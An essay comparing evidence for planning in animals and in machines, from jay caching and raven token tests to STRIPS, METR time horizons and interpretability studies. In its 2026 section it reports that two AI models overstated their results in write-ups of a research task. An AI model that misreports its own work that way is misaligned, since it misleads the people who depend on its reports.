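California scrub-jays hide spare food and come back for it. In 2007, Nicola Clayton's team at Cambridge tested whether they would store food where they were going to be hungry. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. On six mornings, each bird spent two hours in one of two compartments, one that always had food and one that never did. For the rest of the day the bird could eat freely, but the researchers ground up the food so the birds couldn't store any (*A meal plan for birds*, Science News Explores).

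On the sixth evening, the jays got whole pine nuts and could enter both compartments. Milius reports in Science News that the eight jays put most of their nuts in the compartment where they had gotten no breakfast. In a second experiment, the jays had gotten peanuts in one compartment and kibble in the other in the mornings, and they stored more of each food where it had been missing.

The experiment's main strength is that the jays had never stored food in these compartments before, so no earlier reward could have taught them where to put it. Other caching experiments don't rule out this kind of learning. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson report in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* that scrub-jays store less of a food that has regularly gone bad or disappeared by the time they return, but the birds could have learned to do this from those losses. In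 the experiments that bear most directly on the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, researchers fed jays one food until they no longer wanted it, and the birds still stored that food if they were going to want it later. But these jays stored and recovered food several times, so they may have repeated whatever had worked the first time.

The breakfast experiment has a different rival explanation, called compensatory caching. Jays may tend to store a food wherever they have seen little of it, which spreads their supplies and limits what a thief can take. This tendency would produce the same choices even if the jays were not planning for the next day.

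Amodio and colleagues tested Eurasian jays, a related species, in an experiment where planning and compensatory caching would lead to opposite choices. The birds rotated through three compartments over nine mornings, with food available every other morning. For some birds, one compartment had food on two of its three mornings, but the pattern implied that there would be none on their next morning there. A planner should store food in that compartment, whereas a bird compensating for past scarcity should prefer one where food had been rarer.

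The six jays instead spread their food about evenly across the compartments, both in this experiment and in an earlier one with two kinds of food. Among the explanations that Amodio and colleagues compared, an even spread had a probability of 72 per cent, compensatory caching 16 per cent and planning 0.2 per cent. But each bird had only one test, after morning sessions of 15 minutes instead of two hours, and wild jays are unlikely to meet food supplies that alternate daily. The result therefore does not favour compensatory caching as the explanation of what the scrub-jays did, but it is a reason to repeat the scrub-jay experiment, as Amodio and colleagues recommend.

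### Apes and ravens saving tools

In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) gave a spoon test to bonobos and orangutans. The apes first learned to get grapes out of a container by pushing a plastic pipe into it. In the test, a clear panel blocked the container, and the pipe lay in the room with three useless objects. The ape then had to leave, and the researchers cleared away whatever it hadn't taken. When the ape came back an hour later, the researchers had removed the panel. To get the grapes, the ape had to choose the pipe, carry it out and bring it back.

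The six apes managed this in 7 of 16 trials on average, according to Science News, with individual scores from 2 to 15. Picking one of the four objects at random would have given them the pipe in 4 of the 16 trials on average. Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* reports that with a 14-hour overnight delay, a bonobo called Kuno succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, and Dokana, the best orangutan, succeeded in more than half.

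The psychologist Daniel Povinelli told Science News that the apes might just have learned to associate having the pipe with getting grapes, because they had trained with the pipe but knew nothing about the other objects. Most of them also didn't bring the pipe back consistently until halfway through the experiment, as one would expect if they were learning an association.

Mulcahy and Call had tried to rule out this explanation. They rewarded new apes for bringing back the right tool, with no apparatus to use it on, and these apes mostly failed. But these apes got the reward long after picking up the tool and never used the tool to get it, which also makes learning by association harder.

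Corvids, the bird family that includes jays, ravens and crows, had done well in caching experiments, but critics suspected a specialised talent for storing food. *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) therefore tested planning with two skills that ravens don't normally show in the wild. Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each task. In one task, they learned to drop a stone into an apparatus to release food. In the other, they learned to exchange a token for food with a person. They could also learn that certain other objects were useless. In the main test, a raven chose from a tray holding the stone or token and three of the useless objects, then waited 15 minutes or 17 hours for a chance to use the chosen object.

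In a harder version, the tray also held a small treat that the raven could eat immediately, although the food it could earn by waiting was better. Every raven took the treat when the tray held no stone or token.

| Test | Delay | Correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apes, bringing back the pipe | 1 hour | 7 of 16 on average | 4 of 16 |
| Kuno, bringing back the pipe | 14 hours | 8 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
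| Ravens, choosing the stone | 15 minutes | 50 of 56 | 14 of 56 |
| Ravens, choosing the token | 15 minutes | 143 of 144 | 36 of 144 |
| Ravens, choosing the stone | 17 hours | 17 of 18 | 4.5 of 18 |
| Ravens, choosing the token | 17 hours | 24 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Ravens, stone with a treat on the tray | 15 minutes | 31 of 42 | 8.4 of 42 |
| Ravens, token with a treat on the tray | 15 minutes | 41 of 56 | 11.2 of 56 |

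The chance column gives the expected score for an animal that always takes one object at random. The raven figures show how often the birds chose the right object, which is easier than the apes' task of carrying it away and bringing it back. The ravens didn't always use what they had chosen, and in the 15-minute test they exchanged about 78 per cent of the tokens. One bird left the stone task early because she had invented a way to open the apparatus without a stone.

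Kabadayi and Osvath gave two reasons to think this was more than habit. All the ravens chose the right object on their first trial, before they could have learned that saving it would earn them a reward. The birds also took the delay into account. With the treat on the tray, they picked the stone or token about 74 per cent of the time when they had to wait 15 minutes, but every time when they could use it at once. Kabadayi and Osvath reasoned that the delay shouldn't have mattered if the ravens simply liked the stone.

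### A planner without foresight

Lind built a simulated animal that can't imagine the future, and tested whether it would get similar scores. It stores two sorts of values. One, *v*, is the value of doing a particular thing on seeing a particular object, such as taking a stone on seeing it. The other, *w*, is the value of seeing the object in the first place. After each action, the animal updates both values according to what it sees next:

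Δ*v* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

Δ*w* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here Δ means "the change in", *u*′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, such as food, and *w*′ is the value the animal has learned to give it. The learning rate α could differ between the equations, but Lind set it to 0.2 in both, so each update moves the old value a fifth of the way toward the new evidence. The first equation alone gives ordinary learning by reward, and adding the second makes the rabbit's click rewarding.

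A raven learning to use the stone shows how the equations work. As in Lind's simulation, the food is worth 6 and every action starts with a value of 1. For simplicity, the apparatus starts with no value, and this example ignores the small amount that Lind subtracts for each action. On the first trial, the bird takes the stone and sees the apparatus, which isn't worth anything yet, so the value of taking the stone falls from 1 to 0.8. Then it drops the stone in and gets the food, which raises the value of the apparatus from 0 to 1.2, a fifth of 6. On the second trial, taking the stone leads to the apparatus, which is now worth 1.2, so the value of taking the stone rises by a fifth of the gap between 0.8 and 1.2, to 0.88.

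| Completed trials | Value of seeing the apparatus | Value of taking the stone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 4.03 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 4.99 | 3.15 |

The apparatus gains value from the food, and the stone then gains value from the apparatus. After eight trials, the minimum in the ravens' training, taking the stone has a value of 3.15, even though the bird has never got food from the stone itself. Five failed attempts with a useless object lower the value of taking that object from 1 to 0.33.

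The simulated bird picks each object with a probability proportional to *e*^(β*v*), where *v* is the object's value, so it doesn't always take the most valuable one. Lind set β, which controls how closely choices follow the values, to 1. This gives about 23.3 (*e*^3.15) for the stone and about 1.4 (*e*^0.33) for each useless object. With one stone and three useless objects on the tray, the bird takes the stone with probability 23.3 ÷ (23.3 + 3 × 1.4), or about 85 per cent. The real ravens took it 89 per cent of the time. Adding a treat worth 2 to the tray lowers the calculated probability to about 67 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the ravens.

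Without the second equation, the apparatus never gains any value, so the value of taking the stone falls with every trial, reaching 0.17 after eight. The bird would then choose the stone about 22 per cent of the time, slightly below chance, and would usually prefer the treat. Simple reward learning therefore can't explain the ravens' choices, but it can once objects on the way to food become rewarding too.

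The calculation assumes that the bird completes the sequence in every training trial. In Lind's own simulations, with 500 subjects each, the simulated ravens chose the stone somewhat less often than real ravens did, but the token results were closer to those of the real birds. The simulated apes did worse than the simulated ravens, as in the experiments. Lind suggests this was because the apes had less training and no chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. The simulations matched the experiments least well for the ape control without an apparatus.

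Lind's model also counters both of Kabadayi and Osvath's arguments. The stone is already valuable before the first test, so success on the first trial needs no foresight. The delay matters because a raven that had to wait got no food for choosing the stone from the tray until later, whereas without a delay each correct choice could bring food at once. Seventeen hours makes little difference to the stored values, since a trained animal doesn't forget overnight what a token is good for.

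The close match in numbers is weak evidence about real ravens, because Lind chose the values of the food and the treat without being able to measure them. The ravens may have chosen the object by imagining the apparatus, but the experiments couldn't show this because the same object was always the right choice and kept getting them food throughout. Lind adds that the model doesn't cover food-storing specialists, so it doesn't explain the scrub-jay breakfast experiment.

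### Crows choosing between useful tools

A better spoon test offers several tools that have all been useful before, only one of which fits the coming problem. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test. The team, which included researchers who had disagreed about earlier animal planning studies, registered the method in advance.

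The crows first learned to use three tools, each with its own apparatus: a stick to get meat out of a tube, a stone to knock down a platform, and a hook to put into a dispenser. They then learned the test routine with only the tube. A crow saw the apparatus with food in it for a minute, then moved to another compartment. Five minutes later it chose one of five items from a tray: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a piece of food. After ten more minutes it could return to the apparatus. The stick was the best choice in training trials where the tube held meat and the tray held only apple, but in other trials the two foods were swapped and it was better to take the meat from the tray.

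Nine crows began the training and four completed it. Each of the four then had ten test trials, five with the platform and five with the dispenser, neither of which they had seen in this routine before. Choosing at random would give 2 correct on average. The crows scored 9, 7, 7 and 3.

Lind's model, with one stored value for each tool, can't reproduce this. The stick had earned the most food during the routine, so a crow that followed stored values would have favoured it, but the stick was never correct in the test. The crows had to change their choice according to what they had seen five minutes before. Boeckle and colleagues also considered that the crows might have learned to ignore the ball and the apple, which would leave three options and raise the score expected by chance to 3.3. The three successful crows still scored significantly higher than that.

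Boeckle and colleagues think associative learning is an unlikely explanation, because the test used new combinations with time gaps, and a tool that was right in one trial was wrong in the next. But they don't rule it out completely. In training, the crows had used the stone whenever they saw the platform, so remembering the platform might make the stone attractive even if the crow wasn't thinking about going back to it. Associating the stone with a remembered cue goes beyond Lind's model but falls short of imagining a future event. The two kinds of trial also alternated, so a crow that switched between stone and hook each time would have done well. This strategy is possible even though repeating the last successful tool would have failed.

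Boeckle and colleagues suggest a useful control in which experimenters visibly remove or destroy the apparatus after the crow has seen it. A crow that picks the stone because the platform reminds it of stones should still pick it, but one that expects to use the stone should switch to the apple. This test uses the same logic as the one with the rat and the sweet pellets, but changes the problem instead of the reward.

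Boeckle and colleagues also describe a test in which children chose between two attractive objects, only one of which would solve a problem they had seen. Children under five chose at chance, although they could remember the problem. The crows had long training in using the tools and took 20 to 25 trials to learn the routine, so these results don't show that crows plan better than four-year-olds. The children's result shows that remembering a problem isn't enough for choosing the right tool for it.

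### Whether success follows rank

Some results fit the ladder. Kabadayi and Osvath write that great apes pass spoon tests with tools and tokens, while monkeys do not. But chimpanzees did worse than bonobos and orangutans at saving tokens for barter, and ravens outperformed all three. Corvids and primates last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, so if both groups plan, they probably evolved the ability separately.

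Close relatives can also differ. In 2021, William Roberts, David Sherry and colleagues gave Canada jays a version of the breakfast test. Canada jays, like scrub-jays, are corvids that depend on stored food. Unlike scrub-jays, they stored more where food had usually been available. Any general scale of intelligence would put these two birds close together, so their rank is unlikely to explain the difference.

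Squirrel monkeys did better than rhesus macaques on a test of planning for future thirst, although macaques have much larger brains. In 2006 Naqshbandi and Roberts let squirrel monkeys choose between one date and four. Eating dates makes monkeys thirsty, and the experimenters took the water away, returning it much sooner if the monkey had picked one date. The monkeys gradually switched to one date, although they weren't thirsty when they chose. Rats in a similar test didn't switch, and neither did rhesus macaques in a later study. The squirrel monkeys may have learned from repeated bad experiences instead of foreseeing their thirst, but anyone relying on the ladder would still expect macaques to learn this too.

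An animal may also fail because of how the test is set up, as with the cats and the small cylinder. *Why might animals remember?* (Boyle and Brown, 2024) describes gibbons that did badly at picking up a stick to pull in food. Gibbons live in trees, and the shape of their hands makes it hard to lift things off the ground. When the objects were at shoulder height, the gibbons did as well as other apes. The Canada jays, rats and macaques might likewise plan in some other setting. Until someone finds that setting, their results are evidence against a fixed order of species, but they don't prove that these animals can't plan.

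### Detours and tools carried in the wild

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* would rank low on an intelligence ladder, yet they appear to plan routes. They hunt other spiders and often approach them indirectly. In experiments by Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson, a *Portia* on a raised perch could see its prey and two walkways, only one of which led to the prey. To reach either walkway, the spider had to climb down, losing sight of the prey. The spiders chose the right walkway more often than expected by chance.

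A *Portia* spider chooses a walkway before it has used that route, so a stored value for the walkway can't explain the choice. The planning may still be simple. Spiders on the perch appear to look along the walkways and turn their gaze back when they find a gap, so a spider may only need to keep looking until it finds an unbroken line, then head for the end of it. The spider plans in a narrow sense, because it settles on a route before taking it, but this gives no reason to think that it could choose a tool to use the next day.

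Wild chimpanzees prepare in more varied ways. *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* (Musgrave, Koni and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 25 hours of video of termite-gathering in the Republic of Congo, along with recordings of chimpanzees collecting honey and water. At underground nests, chimpanzees push a strong stick into the soil to open a tunnel, then fish for termites with a thin, flexible stem. The sticks last for weeks or months, and chimpanzees leave them at the nest. The stems are fragile, and the plants chimpanzees prefer to make them from grow about six metres from the nest on average.

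Adult chimpanzees arrived with 120 of the 143 fishing stems they used, but only 4 of the 21 sticks. They picked up 13 of the sticks at the nest. They never brought the small twigs they use to clear holes in above-ground nests, a job almost any twig can do. So they mostly carried the tool they couldn't count on finding. Juveniles brought a smaller share of their stems (28 of 46), as expected if chimpanzees get better at preparing when they grow up.

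Learning could produce this pattern too. A chimpanzee that has often reached a nest without a stem and had to go back for one may develop a habit of picking stems on the way. Some chimpanzees may also have found termites at the nest and left to fetch a tool before the camera recorded them. Musgrave and colleagues expected the chimpanzees to be planning for a hunger they already felt, so their study doesn't test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

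Musgrave and colleagues cite stronger evidence from chimpanzees that crack nuts in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast. The chimpanzees prefer a heavy hammer when the anvil is near and a lighter one when it is far away, even if they can't see the anvil. To choose this way, they have to balance the hammer's usefulness against the effort of carrying it to a place they remember. A single stored value for each hammer couldn't explain these choices, although a learned rule linking distance to weight might.

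Apes can also make fewer tools than they will need. In *Apes produce tools for future use*, Juliane Bräuer and Josep Call gave chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans time to make tools before brief access to food that required eight tools, one tool or none. When the apes needed eight, they made fewer than two on average, according to Musgrave and colleagues. They may have understood that they would need a tool without working out how many.

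### What planning depends on

Memory for past events is a good candidate for a prerequisite of planning. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, describe Clive Wearing, a musician who lost most of his hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, to a viral infection. He can still talk, play the organ and conduct a choir, but he can't recall his past or imagine his future. Brain scans of healthy people also show similar activity when they remember the past and when they imagine the future.

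The animal evidence is compatible with this. Scrub-jays remember what they stored, where and how long ago. Rats can remember events they had no reason to memorise. In one experiment Zentall describes, rats smelled a series of odours while foraging and could then pick out the third from last in a surprise test. If rats have such memories but can't prepare for a future thirst, memory may be necessary for that kind of planning but not sufficient. *Portia*'s planning also depends on memory, since the spider has to remember the route after losing sight of its prey.

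Even if planning requires memory, better memory doesn't always bring better planning. Musgrave and colleagues cite a study in which the people who remembered small details best found it harder to set aside their current feelings when planning ahead. Memory for events doesn't separate simple animals from clever ones either. Cuttlefish have no hippocampus, but they also seem to remember what they found, where and when.

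Causal reasoning looks less like a prerequisite for planning. New Caledonian crows failed the causal test modelled on wind-shaken fruit, which two-year-old children passed. But the crows chose the right tool for a later problem, which children under five failed to do. Taken at face value, these results mean that neither causal reasoning nor planning requires the other. However, the children and crows had different training, and crows might reason well about causes when using a familiar tool.

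It is harder to tell whether planning requires self-control. Lind's simulated raven turns down a treat simply because it has learned to value the stone more. If real ravens do the same, their self-control may come from the same learning that makes planning unnecessary.

Different kinds of planning probably also have different prerequisites. Predicting what a lever will do requires knowledge of actions and their outcomes. A *Portia* spider needs to see a route and remember it. To store food for future hunger, an animal has to set aside what it wants now. Rats appear to be able to predict what a lever will do but not to plan for future thirst. A spider or a crow can therefore have one kind of planning without the abilities that came before it in human ancestry.

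## Planning in machines

Machines could plan before they could do most of what a mouse does. Around 1970, a robot worked out how to move boxes between rooms, using a computer that Moravec ranked well below an insect. Language models can now finish software projects that take a person days, although household robots are still rare.

### Shakey's search

From 1966 to 1972, researchers at SRI, a laboratory in California, worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera and a radio link to a large computer. Its tasks required planning, finding routes and rearranging simple objects, according to *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984). The computer ran at about 0.25 million instructions per second (MIPS). Moravec compared the arrival of computer-controlled robots to that of the first many-celled animals with nervous systems. On his ladder, a machine can't rehearse its actions in a model of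 the world until it reaches 5 million MIPS, 20 million times the speed of Shakey's computer.

Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, did a simple version of this. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) wrote that programs of its kind "search a space of 'world models'" for one in which the goal holds. Each world model describes a possible state of the world, such as which room each box is in. For each action, STRIPS also stored what must be true beforehand and what the action changes.

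Suppose three rooms, A, B and C, are in a row, with a robot in A and a box in B. The robot can move to a neighbouring room, and it can push the box along if they start in the same room. Its goal is to get the box to C and return to A. A basic planner lists every situation that one action could produce, then every new situation that two actions could produce, and so on until it finds one that meets the goal.

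| Number of actions | New situations (robot's room, box's room) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (A, B) |
| 1 | (B, B) |
| 2 | (A, A), (C, B), (C, C) |
| 3 | (B, A), (B, C) |
| 4 | (C, A), (A, C) |

The planner finds the goal, (A, C), four actions from the start. Tracing back from there gives the plan: go to B, push the box to C, return to B, return to A. The first action takes the robot out of the room where it has to finish, so a robot that never undid any part of its goal could not start. The planner needs no history of rewards and, like a *Portia* spider choosing a walkway, can find a route it has never used.

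This example has only nine possible situations, but one with 20 rooms and five boxes would have 64 million (20⁶). Planners therefore need ways to ignore unpromising actions. STRIPS looked for actions that would reduce the difference between the current situation and the goal. For finding routes, researchers on the project developed A*, a method that first extends the partial route with the lowest total of distance covered and estimated distance remaining.

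People gave Shakey its final goal and programmed its possible actions. The STRIPS program chose the subgoals, such as getting to the box first, and returned a sequence of actions (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972). In this respect Shakey was more independent than Moravec's mouselike robot, which chooses only steps.

Shakey was much worse at carrying out its plans. The lecture notes *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics* explain that the original 1969 design could efficiently find only trivial plans and did not check whether its actions had worked. Almost every plan of any length failed at some point because a wheel slipped or a measurement was wrong. In 1971, the researchers redesigned the system, leaving the details of moving and pushing to special-purpose routines.

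### Moravec's paradox

Chess shows the same gap between reasoning and movement. By 1978, chess programs regularly played at a good amateur level (Moravec, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*). Two years later, the Stanford Cart robot needed five hours to cover 30 metres of an obstacle course. According to *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), two desk-sized computers could by then play like grandmasters if someone typed in the moves, but the best robot for finding and moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

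People now call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Reasoning that people find hard is often easy for machines, while seeing and moving, which a toddler does without effort, are hard for them. Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do both very efficiently. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They overrate its difficulty because they have had no competitors in reasoning.

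Moravec estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. The gap between its best and worst abilities, measured against a person's, was therefore a factor of a trillion. Placing such a machine on any single rung would badly misrepresent most of its abilities. Moravec avoided this by basing his rungs on vision, where machines were weakest.

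Another possible explanation, which has less to do with evolution, is that planning is easy for machines when people can write down the world model and hard when the machine has to learn it. The rules of chess give a program a complete and exact model. A robot in a kitchen has to build its model from camera images and may be wrong about where the cup is or whether the floor is wet.

Even with a perfect model, planning well can take a lot of computing power. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking two moves ahead for each side means considering 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, sequences. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) rates Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as equivalent to a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS. Moravec thought this supported his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the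 human brain. It does support the idea that more computing power makes a better chess player, but Deep Blue could do nothing that a mouse does, even though it had 30 times the power of his mouselike robot.

### Planning puzzles for language models

A language model writes text one piece at a time, and nobody programs a search like Shakey's into it. Developers turn the model into an agent by letting it use tools, such as a command line, and feeding the results back to it so that its next action can depend on them. Researchers have to judge from its behaviour whether it plans, as they do with animals.

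Researchers can test planning by giving models formal puzzles. In Blocksworld, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks into a target arrangement, moving one block at a time. A program accepts the plan only if every move is possible when it is made and the final arrangement is correct. The model has to write the whole plan without trying any of it, so it can't succeed by correcting mistakes as it goes.

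A model might still succeed by remembering the many examples of block-stacking in its training text, so researchers also use a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same logic but gives the actions names like "attack" and "feast". *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6 per cent of the plain puzzles, but no such model solved even 5 per cent of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8 per cent of the plain puzzles and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24 per cent of larger plain puzzles that needed 20 to 40 steps.

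A year later, the gap between language models and conventional planning programs had narrowed. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. All the language models tested did worse when the names in the problems were disguised, though the drop was smaller than in earlier studies.

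Disguising the names makes no difference to a conventional planner, so the language models must have had some help from familiar words. But they could not have solved long problems with disguised names from familiarity alone, because they had to keep track of what each action would change. This is good evidence of planning, in the sense of working out what actions will lead to. However, the puzzle world is exact, and people state its rules in full.

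### How long a task models can finish

Most real tasks have no complete list of rules. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on more realistic work, mostly in software. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then has AI agents attempt it. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

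METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. Putting both figures into the formula gives a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would still fail about 5 per cent of tasks that take a person two minutes, but would finish more than 20 per cent of those that take 40 hours. Its success rate therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at the horizon.

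Horizons have grown faster than some experts expected. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50 per cent horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains why, by March, she thought this prediction was much too cautious (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, although the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

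METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR had to add much longer tasks to its test set to measure this.

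The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between people. Changing the tasks can also affect the growth rate. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

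Successive doublings of the time horizon are also not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

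Results from everyday work are much less impressive. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. Naam estimated that the leading models of September 2026 would have an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make the internal horizons about 12 and 9 minutes.

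The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a general index of AI capability, so the true gap may be smaller. Naam also discusses the objection that real work includes tasks nobody could finish as described. But METR's own guide, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, acknowledges that agents do substantially worse when they are scored on the overall quality of their work and not only on what an algorithm can check. For example, a colleague may refuse to use code that passes every test.

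A long horizon is also only indirect evidence of planning. Some tasks take a person a week because every step depends on earlier ones, and others take a week because there is a lot to do. Software also lets an agent try something, read the error message and try again, which can replace a good deal of foresight. Trial and error would work much less well for a task in which the first mistake can't be undone, such as demolishing a building.

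### Looking ahead inside a network

Researchers can sometimes check for planning more directly, by examining the activity inside a neural network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line that ended in "grab it", they found activity representing "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line, which later ended in that word. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

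The model was therefore choosing earlier words to suit a later one, even though its basic training was in predicting the next piece of text. The changed endings show that the model was using its representation of the later word.

The neural network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which can suggest a strong move without any search, also looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined positions with one clearly best line of play and could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity 92 per cent of the time. When they interfered with the activity that represented future moves, the network played worse.

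*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network learned by model-free training, with no built-in model of the game. Yet the researchers could read its planned routes for the boxes from its internal activity and change its behaviour by altering those routes.

This result undermines the boundary between the second and third rungs of Moravec's ladder. Moravec assumed that a robot that learns from reward would not rehearse its actions until programmers had built it a simulator. The Sokoban network learned something like a simulator from reward alone. Knowing how a system was trained is therefore not enough to tell whether it plans. This is also a reason to be cautious about explaining animal behaviour by model-free learning.

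A line of verse, two turns of chess and a small puzzle are all far shorter than a week of software work. An agent doing such work probably keeps much of its plan in notes it writes to itself, and evidence about rhymes is little help in judging how well those notes guide it.

### Who chose the goals in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The agents' combined running time was about 880,000 hours, or a century. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

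Mathematicians had posed the problem long before, and OpenAI chose to work on it, so the agents did not choose their final goal. They did have to find intermediate results that the problem doesn't mention, which involves choosing subgoals. How much of this they did alone is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If people supplied the main idea, the agents deserve less credit for choosing the subgoals, though they still did an enormous amount of reasoning.

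Models did much worse when they had to invent a method for training AI. Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asked two models to match a method that people had recently invented and the models had not seen. Each could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models did better but already knew of the method, and they still did not fully solve the task.

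METR's November update included similar failures. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

| Task | Who set the final goal | What the system chose | Result |
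|---|---|---|---|
| Shakey's boxes | The person giving the task | Subgoals, using actions that people had programmed | Good plans, often badly carried out |
| Week-long software tasks | METR | Subgoals and steps | Success about half the time |
| The Navier–Stokes problem | Mathematicians and OpenAI | Subgoals, though how many is disputed | A computer-checked proof |
| A new training method | Epoch AI | Which ideas to try, and how | 15 and 2 per cent of the human gain |
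| New tests of AI | METR | What to test, and how | None judged useful |

In every case people chose the final goal, and the system had at least some freedom to choose subgoals. Systems with the same grade of independence therefore produced results as different as a famous proof and a 2 per cent improvement. The results probably differ partly because progress is easier to check in some tasks than in others. A computer can verify each step of a proof, but an agent has no early way to tell that a research idea is dull or that a test measures the wrong thing. Developers also train models by rewarding answers that they can check automatically, so models get more practice at tasks with such answers.

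### LeCun's claim that language models cannot plan

LeCun has continued to deny that current systems can plan. In April 2026, he told an audience at Brown University that almost no AI agents could predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, Brown University, 2026).

Part of this disagreement is about what "planning" means. STRIPS fits LeCun's definition, a search over a world model, almost exactly, so by that definition Shakey could plan in 1971. A language model that writes out a correct plan may not count, because nobody can identify a separate world model and a separate search inside it. This difference affects reliability, because a program with an explicit search can guarantee that its plan works in its model, whereas a language model can write a plausible plan that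 contains an impossible step. But the difference doesn't establish what either system can achieve.

The other part is factual. LeCun's claim that almost no agents can predict what their actions will do is wrong for text, code and mathematics. If it were right, agents should fail at tasks that require such prediction, and in these fields they don't. The disguised puzzles are the clearest evidence, since the model has to get every consequence right before any action is carried out. The work on rhymes and Sokoban shows that networks can represent a later outcome and use it to choose what to do now.

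The success of agents is another problem for LeCun. At Davos in January 2026, he said he couldn't imagine building agents that were unable to predict the consequences of their actions (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Developers have now built agents that finish a week's work. Either those agents can predict consequences, or agents can do that much work without predicting them. LeCun could still say that agents that predict badly are unsafe, but that is a weaker claim.

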